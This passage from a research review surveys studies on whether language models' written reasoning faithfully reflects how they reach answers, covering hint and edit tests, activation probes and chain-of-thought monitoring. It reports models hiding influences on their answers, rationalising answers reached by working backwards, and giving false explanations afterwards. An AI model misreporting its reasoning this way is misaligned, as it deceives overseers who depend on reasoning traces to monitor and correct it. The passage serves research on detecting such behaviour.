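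Lanham and colleagues found that Claude models depended on their reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. Later work suggests that this dependence also varies within a single piece of reasoning. Young cites a 2026 study by Ye and colleagues in which the reasoning text had less and less influence on the answer after its first 70% to 85%.

### Putting a thought into the reasoning

Newer edit tests insert text the model would never have written. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in over 99% of the normal lists. The researchers then added a sentence about avoiding Einstein to the thinking text. Some versions gave an extreme reason (he was human and the model hated humans), and others gave a plausible one (pseudoscientific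 groups had misused his name). Afterwards they asked the model why it had left Einstein out.

The table averages 50 such requests, with 100 responses to each.

| Model | Expected item listed: no insertion | Extreme reason | Plausible reason | Admits extreme reason | Admits plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
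| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The insertions clearly changed the answers, but "I must avoid Einstein" is a direct instruction. The experiment therefore shows that a model will follow an instruction in its thinking text, but not that it relies on each ordinary step it writes for itself.

The follow-up question separately tests whether a model gives an accurate explanation afterwards. The models often gave other reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Anyone repeating the experiment should check that the inserted sentence is still in the model's input when the follow-up question is asked, because some chat formats remove earlier thinking text before the next turn.

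*Thought Branches* (2025) describes regenerating the rest of the reasoning from different points, without using artificial sentences, to find which sentences make the hinted answer more likely. This could distinguish a hint that causes one bad step from one that slightly biases many steps.

### When the reasoning is silent but still matters

A model could fail the hint test and still depend on its written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had not mentioned a hint and replaced all of it with a single "...". This edit is simpler than Lanham and colleagues' filler edit because it also removes the extra tokens. If the answer changed, they counted the reasoning as faithful in the limited sense that it had affected the answer.

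In many settings, more than 20% of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed this one. When black squares marked the suggested answer, the share reached 60% for Llama-3.2-3B and was up to 72% in tests of two larger models. When the hint was in the metadata, though, nearly all the larger models' reasoning failed both tests, except for Qwen3-32B's on one dataset.

They also tested how the hint reached the answer, by swapping reasoning between prompts. Suppose a model gives the hinted option a probability of 10% with no hint and its original reasoning:

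- Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 25%. The hint's direct effect is 15 percentage points.
- Removing the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability to 40%. The indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 30 points.

The professor hint had a clear indirect effect in the three small models tested, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata hints and smaller for black squares.

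A hint, such as a professor's opinion, can change which facts or arguments a model writes down even if the reasoning never explicitly mentions it, which complicates the conclusion usually drawn from Turpin and colleagues' experiments. If those arguments then lead to the answer, a reader learns something true about how the model reached it, but not that the hint made the model choose them.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. As further evidence, they sampled many responses and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 responses. But a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would also reach about 89%, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. The chance rises with k for any model that sometimes mentions the hint, so a high value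 for 16 responses is little help to someone who reads only one.

### The consistency test

Both tests so far involve tampering, so they don't show whether the same problems appear on ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, avoid tampering by asking a comparison in both directions. They might ask whether one film came out later than another, then swap the films. One answer should be yes and the other no. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out more generally that each response can look coherent until someone compares it with the response to a related prompt.

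In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 responses, and in the response shown it correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. When the researchers asked instead whether the salt flat is south of the river, the right answer was yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 responses. This time it argued that a place can't meaningfully be south of another on a different continent.

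The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met all three of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least five points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

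The last two conditions help separate a steady bias from ordinary mistakes. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before instruction training | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% |
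| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

The lowest rates of unfaithfulness are hard to distinguish from errors in the test. After several rounds of filtering, one of the researchers still judged about 2% of a sample of pairs ambiguous. That would be around 97 pairs in the full set, while DeepSeek R1 had only 18 unfaithful pairs. GPT-4o-mini had about 650, more than ambiguity at that rate could explain.

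Refusing to answer also lowers the rate. With the smaller thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one response without a clear answer to 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% for the larger budget. Its rate of 0.04% may therefore partly reflect caution.

A contradiction does not prove that the model chose an answer first and looked for reasons afterwards. Reversing a question could make the model recall a different release date for the same film, and the wrong date could lead to the wrong answer. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved changed facts but no change of argument. In about 18%, only the argument changed, as with the river and the salt flat, which is clearer evidence that the model chose the answer first.

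Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for invalid steps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university maths competition. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, although its text contains no such examination. Models that write long reasoning made fewer of these invalid steps than ordinary models.

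A bad step does not by itself make the reasoning unfaithful, but some models also classified their own steps as clearly illogical when asked about them separately. This is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, though it shows only that a model can recognise the error when prompted, not that it did so while writing the solution.

### Problems that require written steps

The main objection to the hint test is that its hints are too simple. A model can read "the answer is B" and choose B in a single pass, without writing anything about the hint. Leaving out such a hint may be weak evidence about whether the model's written reasoning is faithful on tasks it can't do without writing out steps.

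METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the faithfulness of written reasoning with questions the models could not answer without a clue. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that when a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect from the reasoning that the model had used it. This is a lower standard than full faithfulness, because the monitor only has to detect that the model used the clue.

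Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that the objection does not apply when a task requires written reasoning but a particular influence on the answer does not. In their example, a model making a diagnosis must first write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take the patient's age into account in one pass without mentioning it.

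In one study, researchers tested four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families. They counted written reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without it, so the model could not have just been justifying an answer it already had. They then changed one detail of the prompt and measured how often the answer changed.

Suppose a model makes the right diagnosis 50% of the time when the record states the patient's sex and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Then at least 20 of every 50 right diagnoses, or 40%, depend on that detail. If the model writes that the patient's sex mattered in 4% of its right diagnoses, its reasoning mentions the influence in at most a tenth of the diagnoses that depend on it. This comparison directly measures how often the model is right without the detail, so it doesn't need Chen and colleagues' assumption that chance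 changes are spread evenly.

In a difficult medical-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required written reasoning, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never acknowledged either influence. A doctor might also use a patient's sex without listing it as a reason, so these omissions are less troubling than hiding the use of a leaked answer. They still show that a model can leave out factors that affect its answer, even when it needs written reasoning to get that answer right.

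METR's result therefore holds up best for clues that take several steps to use. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to become reliable when the influence takes up enough consecutive steps, but it did not take up that many in their own experiments. With a long belief story, the reasoning may or may not reveal what influenced the answer. A model may have to write down who was in the room at each point, yet still follow a professor's suggestion about the final answer without mentioning it. If the suggestion were in a code that took several steps to work out, METR's result would give good reason to expect some trace of it in the text.

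## Comparing written reasoning with the model's internal state

Tests that use only a model's text can show that an answer depends on the written reasoning, but not when the model arrived at it. With open models, researchers can look for the answer in the activations while the model is still writing, to find out when it settled on the answer and whether the steps it writes afterwards change anything.

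### When the answer becomes readable

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they answered four-option multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects with exam questions and mainly tests recall. Others came from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

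The researchers used three methods to predict a model's final answer from unfinished reasoning:

- They trained a probe on the activations up to that point.
- They stopped the reasoning and made the model answer at once.
- They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and name the answer it had settled on, or reply that it couldn't tell.

The probe had to combine activations from many tokens. Probes that used one token at a time were right at most 31.85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best combined probe averaged 87.98% accuracy on MMLU-Redux across all points in the reasoning. These figures come from *Reasoning Theater*, an online summary by Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work.

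On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, long before Gemini could identify it. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% as soon as the prompt ended. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

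Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative reasoning. They measure it by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rise as the text gets longer. A score near 0 means the two rise at about the same rate.

| Model and questions | Difference in rate | Tokens saved by stopping early | Share of normal accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
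| DeepSeek R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for R1 than for GPT-OSS. A low score doesn't mean the text reveals everything, because a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of Gemini throughout would still score 0.

The last two columns show the results when the researchers stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident enough and used its prediction as the answer. With a 95% confidence threshold, this saved 68% of R1's tokens on MMLU-Redux. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80%. Most of the text was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer right, but some of it did help, since accuracy fell by about 3%. R1's apparent improvement on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about one question.

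Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. In smaller models trained on R1's output, the answer to an MMLU-Redux question became readable to the probe later in the reasoning. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

Performative reasoning need not contain anything false, and Goodfire says the term does not imply deception. A student who knows the answer to an exam question may still check the other options, and someone reading her notes wouldn't know she had already chosen. The model's text is misleading only if a reader takes it as a record of how the model found the answer.

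The researchers also looked at apparent changes of direction in R1's reasoning, where it backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These responses contained 0.020 changes of direction per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. A "wait" in the text is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but the high-confidence responses also contained changes of direction, and individual ones did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

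### Detecting the influence of a hint

Researchers can also use a probe to look for the reason behind an answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used the hint test to create cases of what they call motivated reasoning, in which a model switches to the hinted option and writes a justification for it that doesn't mention the hint. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on four sets of questions covering general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a label in the prompt's metadata.

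They trained one set of probes on activations from just before the reasoning began and another on activations from its end. They report the results as AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen motivated case than to a randomly chosen case of another kind. Guessing gives 50%. Before the model had written anything, the probes predicted which responses would be motivated with AUCs between 65% and 82%.

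A harder task is telling motivated responses from those in which the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway. The early probes did about as well on this task as GPT-5 nano after it read the complete reasoning. The later probes did better than GPT-5 nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. GPT-5 nano is a small model, so the comparison doesn't show what the best available reader could find in the text.

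It is also unclear whether the probes detected an intention to justify the hint. The two kinds of response differ in whether the hint matches the answer the model gives without one, and a probe could tell them apart by detecting that match alone.

Another probe predicted which option had been hinted. For Qwen on MMLU with the expert hint, the probe's accuracy at one middle layer was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell to near the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, the probe could also identify the hinted option at the end when the model had rejected it, so finding that option in the activations does not show that the model followed the hint.

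### How far the influence of one step reaches

Testing whether a written step affects the answer requires editing that step. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) altered one step at a time, for example changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". They then removed everything after the altered step and measured how much the model still favoured the right answer.

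If m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the best wrong one, then

score = 100 × (m with the original text − m with the altered text) / |m with the original text|.

If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the score is 75, which means the model has lost three quarters of its preference for the right answer. If the margin rises from 8 to 12, the score is −50. The researchers also divide every margin by a model-specific constant, which cancels out of the score.

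The table gives average scores for three kinds of problem: matching brackets, drawing conclusions from rules about invented creatures, and school arithmetic. Each set contained 100 problems.

| Model | Brackets | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.5 | −52.5 | 61.5 |

All three models depended heavily on the written reasoning in arithmetic. On the logic problems, Gemma was right 99% of the time but favoured the right answer more strongly after the reasoning had been altered. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma already had the answer and that the reasoning interfered. However, the alteration turned statements such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" into "No wumpus is a zumpus". This could also explain the result, because the added negatives could push a model towards "False" when that is the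 right answer.

Gemma got none of the bracket problems right when it wrote out its reasoning, although a probe could predict the number of open brackets from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy. As in some failures on belief stories, the model had relevant information but did not use it successfully.

The researchers measured how far the influence reaches by finding the step where an alteration did the most damage. They call this step the reasoning horizon, place it 70% to 85% of the way through the text, and suggest that later steps could be removed. That range describes the average better than the individual results, which ran from 63% to 100% across the nine combinations of model and task. On logic, the horizon was step 11 of 16 for Gemma but the last step for Llama and DeepSeek, which leaves nothing to remove.

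The method also adds an error to the text and removes all the later steps, so a high score could come from either change. Comparing the altered text with the original cut off at the same place would isolate the effect of the error.

### Steps that matter and steps that look important

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each reasoning step without altering the text. After each step, they had the model complete its reasoning 50 times and calculated the share of completions that reached its original answer. A step's importance is the change in this share from the previous step. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the share by more than 10 percentage points.

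The wording of a reasoning step can be misleading about its effect on the answer. In one geometry solution, the model suggested that it may have made an error in setting up the problem and decided to check, but this line had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. Another line suggested that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. That line led the model to a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

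Only about 2% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off are consequential. Du and colleagues tested whether language models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters could identify these steps by reading the text. They did not test human readers. The best untrained judge scored only about a ninth of the maximum achievable given random measurement error.

Training the judges helped, mostly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In those solutions, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the achievable limit. In solutions that ended in the right answer, the figure was 8% to 16%, against a limit of 72%. Part of the difference may be that wrong solutions often go wrong at the step where the model states its final answer, which is easy to spot. The steps that lead to a correct solution are much harder to recognise.

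The researchers also added a hint to 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly. The share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, because with the hint the model was already likely to give the hinted answer when it began to write.

A step may be necessary even if it has no measured importance. Suppose a model has to evaluate a long logical expression and always works out the parts correctly. Every completion will reach the right answer, so no step raises the chance of success, but the model may fail if it cannot write the steps at all. Du and colleagues also describe maths problems as effectively solved before the response begins if the model is likely to succeed from the first step. With thinking mode on, the share of such problems rose from 24% to 61% for Qwen3-1.7B. But the model still wrote out its reasoning in every completion,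 so although its success was predictable, it may not have found the answer before it began writing.

### Two calculations traced through the model

None of these methods shows where a written step came from. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the origins of written steps for a few arithmetic problems in Claude 3.5 Haiku by identifying features in the model's activations and working out which ones influenced others.

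In one problem, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The trace showed that it took the square root of 64, as it had written. When the researchers changed the answer suggested in the prompt, the model still got 8 for the square root of 64 and reached the right result.

In another problem, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said that he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's answer by 5 to get 0.8.

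The researchers then suppressed the features for "4", "5" and division by 5, and the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the intermediate value changed to match. These interventions support the explanation. However, the researchers chose the examples and already suspected what they would find, and their method could not show why the model attended to the suggestion.

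An edit test might well classify the cosine reasoning as faithful. If someone replaced 0.8 with 0.6, the model might multiply by 5 and answer 3, so the answer would depend on the written step. The text is misleading about how the model obtained 0.8, but it may be accurate about what the model did next.

### The route from the prompt to the answer

The information-flow account asks whether the prompt's influence reaches the answer through the written reasoning or bypasses it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* sets three conditions, where P is the prompt, C the written reasoning and A the answer:

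- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning largely determines the answer, so the uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness:** once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so the shared information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Written reasoning violates completeness if it omits a hint that acts directly on the answer. Reasoning that a model writes after settling on an answer may meet the first condition but fail the third.

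The study estimates the second and third conditions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the activations for each token. If the answer is much more sensitive to the reasoning than to the prompt, the reasoning probably has most of the influence on it. The researchers checked the gradient measures on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, and the gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. A different measure of necessity, which compares the model's answers with and without access to the reasoning, ranked them in the wrong order. The check covered only two models, so a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time.

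The researchers also tried to train models to rely more on their reasoning. One method left the model's normal computation unchanged but stopped training from strengthening the direct route from prompt to answer. Across arithmetic with hints, code repair and harder maths, this and similar methods generally shifted the measures as intended and made it easier to see in the text when models used shortcuts.

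The cosine problem exposes a weakness in the account. The suggested answer affects the written value of 0.8, which then gives the final answer of 4. All of the suggestion's influence could therefore pass through the text and meet all three conditions, even though the text presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation. A complete test would also have to check how the prompt led to each written step.

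Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to detect unfaithful reasoning by tracking a model's activations across layers and through the text. Their method, VERITAS, uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to write later. They compared faithful and unfaithful reasoning on the same questions and found the words that best separated the two. In faithful reasoning, words connected with the question's context stayed prominent, and words about checking became more prominent towards the end. In unfaithful reasoning, the context words faded early, and the prominent words shifted towards explaining and reporting.

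A simple classifier trained on these patterns averaged 74.9% balanced accuracy on Qwen3 and 73.7% on Llama 3.1 across five datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on faithful and unfaithful reasoning, so guessing gives 50%. The best alternative method averaged 65.5% on Qwen3 and 64.4% on Llama. Results were much weaker on some material, and one version of VERITAS scored only 60.3% on hard biology questions with Qwen3.

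That accuracy is too low for judging a single response when unfaithful reasoning is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are unfaithful and the classifier labels 75% of each kind correctly. It will flag 75 unfaithful responses and 225 faithful ones, so three quarters of its warnings will be false. It will also reproduce any consistent mistakes in the labels it was trained on.

### Whether an early answer is a commitment

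When a probe detects an answer early, that answer may be final, or the model may still change it. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the programming language Python on which the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90% as R1 worked through the choices. At step 38, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3, where the syntax differs, and changed its answer to C, so stopping at 90% confidence would have kept the wrong answer.

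A probe might also detect only the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on invented puzzles with several possible answers. They probed activations just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate about to be named 96.6% of the time, while another identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, barely above chance. The final answer was easy to read only right before the model wrote it in its conclusion.

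Qwen3-8B in thinking mode gave the reverse result on MMLU questions. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat its own by 23.0. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. This supports Boppana and colleagues' interpretation of recall questions, but the two experiments used different tasks, probes and models, so Han and colleagues could not say why the results differed. A study that reports an early answer should run both probes at the same positions.

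Giving a model an argument for a different answer is the most direct test of whether its early answer is fixed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) applied this test to five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of them reasoning models. On questions about whether a statement contains an anachronism, probes could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, with AUCs from 98.8% to 100%. Yet when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer in more than half of the cases.

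Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with "...". This changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which covered four tasks. The models could usually reach the same answer without the text, though a misleading text could change it. The early probes were weaker on logical deduction (AUCs from 68.8% to 87.8%), where written reasoning often improved accuracy.

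To test whether the early signal affects the answer, they steered the models along the probe's direction. This changed answers more often than steering in an unrelated direction of the same size. In one case, a model that had correctly treated Lionel Messi as a footballer wrote that he was a basketball player and changed its answer to fit. In other cases, the text stayed accurate but the conclusion no longer followed from it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for reasoning models deciding whether to use a tool. Steering changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test, and the text often justified the new decision.

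Cox and colleagues' steering does not establish that the models had chosen an answer before they started writing. They applied it at every token the model wrote, including the answer, so it could have changed the final words directly. Changing the activations only at the end of the prompt would be a better test, because any effect would then have to start from the model's state before it began writing.

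Two further comparisons would separate the effects of the early state and the written reasoning. Researchers could patch the activations at the end of the prompt while keeping the reasoning the same, then change the reasoning while keeping the original activations. If only the first change altered the answer, the early state would determine the answer and the text would have little effect. If only the second did, the early answer would be a guess that the model could revise. If both did, the model would be combining the two. Researchers could also check how often a forced early answer differs from the final one, to measure how often models change their answers without intervention.

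These experiments may be harder to do on reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues tested one, they could sometimes use probes to predict its answer in advance, but steering rarely changed the answer.

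## Testing the reasoning that models write about beliefs

Researchers have rarely applied the hint test or the edit test to belief stories. Studies of the reasoning that models write about beliefs mostly test whether it is correct or convincing, not whether it produced the answer.

### Marking the belief after every sentence

For *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote belief stories by hand and marked what the character should believe after every sentence. In one story, Esther finds an opaque paper bag that contains sweets but has a "vegetables" label. Her belief about the contents is marked "unknown" until she reads the label in the last sentence, when it changes to "vegetables". Where a sentence allowed more than one reading, the researchers accepted more than one belief.

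They wrote seven scenarios and altered each in up to ten ways, using five alterations from Ullman. Each version has 16 questions modelled on Kosinski's, for a total of 1,088. Of these, 136 are the main questions about the character's belief, and the rest are controls like Kosinski's.

The paper swaps the names of the two classic tasks, calling the Sally-Anne story "unexpected content" and the mislabelled container "unexpected transfer". It counts four scenarios as "unexpected content" and three as "unexpected transfer". The four are probably container stories, because the alteration in which the character can't understand the label has eight main questions, two for each of four scenarios.

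The researchers tested six open models from 2023 and 2024, with 33 to 132 billion parameters. The models only answered in one condition, and in the other they listed the character's belief after each sentence before answering. This fixed format made the reasoning easy to score, but it is more rigid than the text models usually write. The researchers left out reasoning models because they could not control the form of those models' reasoning.

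### Where writing out the beliefs helped and hurt

These are the average scores of the six models on the main questions.

| Alteration | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| A known trickster supplies the information | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| The story has irrelevant details | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| The question is about another character | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| The container is transparent | 38.9% | 43.5% |
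| The character filled or labelled the container | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| The character can go by past experience | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| The character can't understand the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| The object is on the container, not in it | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| The object changes by itself | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| The character infers the contents from someone's wish to please her | 37.6% | 25.5% |
| All main questions | 49.9% | 53.8% |

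Reasoning lowered the average for four of the ten alterations. In an example of the last one, Esther gets an opaque gift box from her parents, who know that she loves chocolate truffles and dislikes licorice. The box contains licorice, but she should expect truffles. With reasoning, Mixtral got every question of this type wrong. Nickel and colleagues suggest that an early detail, such as a character's inability to read, loses influence as the model works through later sentences, but they did not test this explanation.

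Each model answered at most 8 to 14 main questions of each type, so a single answer could change its score by 7 points or more. No individual model's drop on these four alterations was statistically significant, nor was any model's overall gain.

The controls make the benefit of reasoning look even smaller. Across all the questions, reasoning slightly lowered accuracy in four of the six models. Only Mixtral improved significantly, from 71.5% to 78.4%.

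### The correlation between reasoning and answers

To measure faithfulness, Nickel and colleagues checked whether correct reasoning went with correct answers. They counted a model's reasoning as correct if the beliefs it listed matched the marked ones in order and ended on the right belief, though the model could skip repeated beliefs.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with these results:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
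|---|---|---|
| Reasoning right | 60 | 5 |
| Reasoning wrong | 10 | 25 |

The measure, called the phi coefficient, is a correlation for two yes-or-no properties. If a and b are the two counts in the top row, and c and d the two in the bottom row,

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

In this example, φ = (60 × 25 − 5 × 10) / √(65 × 35 × 70 × 30) = 1,450 / 2,186, or about 0.66. φ would be 1 if the reasoning and the answer were always right or wrong together, and 0 if whether one was right was unrelated to whether the other was.

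The six models scored between 0.31 and 0.58. The accuracy figures below are for the main questions.

| Model | Answer only | With reasoning | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 62.5% | 69.9% | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 46.6% | 46.6% | 0.55 |
| DBRX | 53.7% | 57.5% | 0.49 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47.4% | 50.4% | 0.43 |
| Vicuna 33B | 42.7% | 49.6% | 0.34 |
| Yi 34B | 46.5% | 48.8% | 0.31 |

Nickel and colleagues conclude that the models are mostly faithful, but the coefficients for Vicuna and Yi are below the researchers' own minimum of 0.4. Llama 2 has the second-highest coefficient even though writing out the beliefs did not change its overall accuracy. Its reasoning may have helped on some stories and hurt on others, but the coefficient can't show whether it did either.

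### Why the correlation does not establish cause

Differences in difficulty between stories could produce a similar coefficient. Suppose a test has 100 easy stories and 100 hard ones, and a model's reasoning and answers don't affect each other. The model gets each right 90% of the time on the easy stories and 10% of the time on the hard ones. On average, it will get both right in 82 stories, both wrong in 82, and only one right in the other 36. The coefficient for all 200 stories is 0.64, although it is zero within each group.

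A hidden computation could also link the written belief and the answer. The model might compute Sally's belief in its activations, for instance with the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found, and then use the result both to write "Sally thinks it is in the basket" and to answer "basket". If that result were wrong, both the sentence and the answer would be wrong. The coefficient would be high even though the sentence had no effect on the answer.

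Models can work out beliefs without writing anything. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) studied immediate answers from Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B to questions about what one character thinks another thinks. For questions the models answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the event that settled the question made the right answer at least 100,000 times less likely. Hiding the paragraphs relevant only to the intermediate beliefs had much smaller effects.

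Part of the correlation also comes from the scoring rule, which counts reasoning as correct only if it ends with the belief that the question asks for. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that five of the six models gained substantially from reasoning only when it was correct, which Nickel and colleagues treat as evidence that correct reasoning matters. The sixth, Mixtral, gained even when its reasoning was wrong.

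The rule can make a model look less faithful too. Suppose a model lists "sweets" as Esther's belief at first, then "vegetables" after she reads the label, and answers "vegetables". The answer matches the last belief listed, but the coefficient counts this as wrong reasoning with a right answer. Checking how often the answer matches the last belief, whether or not that belief is correct, would be more informative. A match still wouldn't rule out a hidden computation that produces both the listed belief and the answer.

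### Starting the reply in the character's shoes

Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, began the model's reply with "Let's put ourselves in A's shoes", replacing A with the character's name, and let the model continue. This technique is called prefilling. They compared it with a plain question and with a reply that began "Let's think step by step". The table gives accuracy on questions about what one character thinks, wants, intends, feels or knows.

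| Model | Test | Plain question | "Step by step" | "A's shoes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | ToMATO | 65.5% | 65.1% | 67.6% |
| Mistral 7B | ToMBench | 49.3% | 48.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | ToMATO | 54.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | ToMBench | 49.2% | 54.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | ToMATO | 81.4% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | ToMBench | 66.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |

The prefill raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on ToMATO's second-order questions by similar amounts whether one character was wrong about another's state of mind (from 62.7% to 67.0%) or right (from 74.9% to 79.3%).

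The name seemed to matter a lot. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ToMATO fell from 62.8% to 29.4% with "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes", and to 16.2% with "shoes of others". Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so some of the fall probably came from replies that gave no clear answer.

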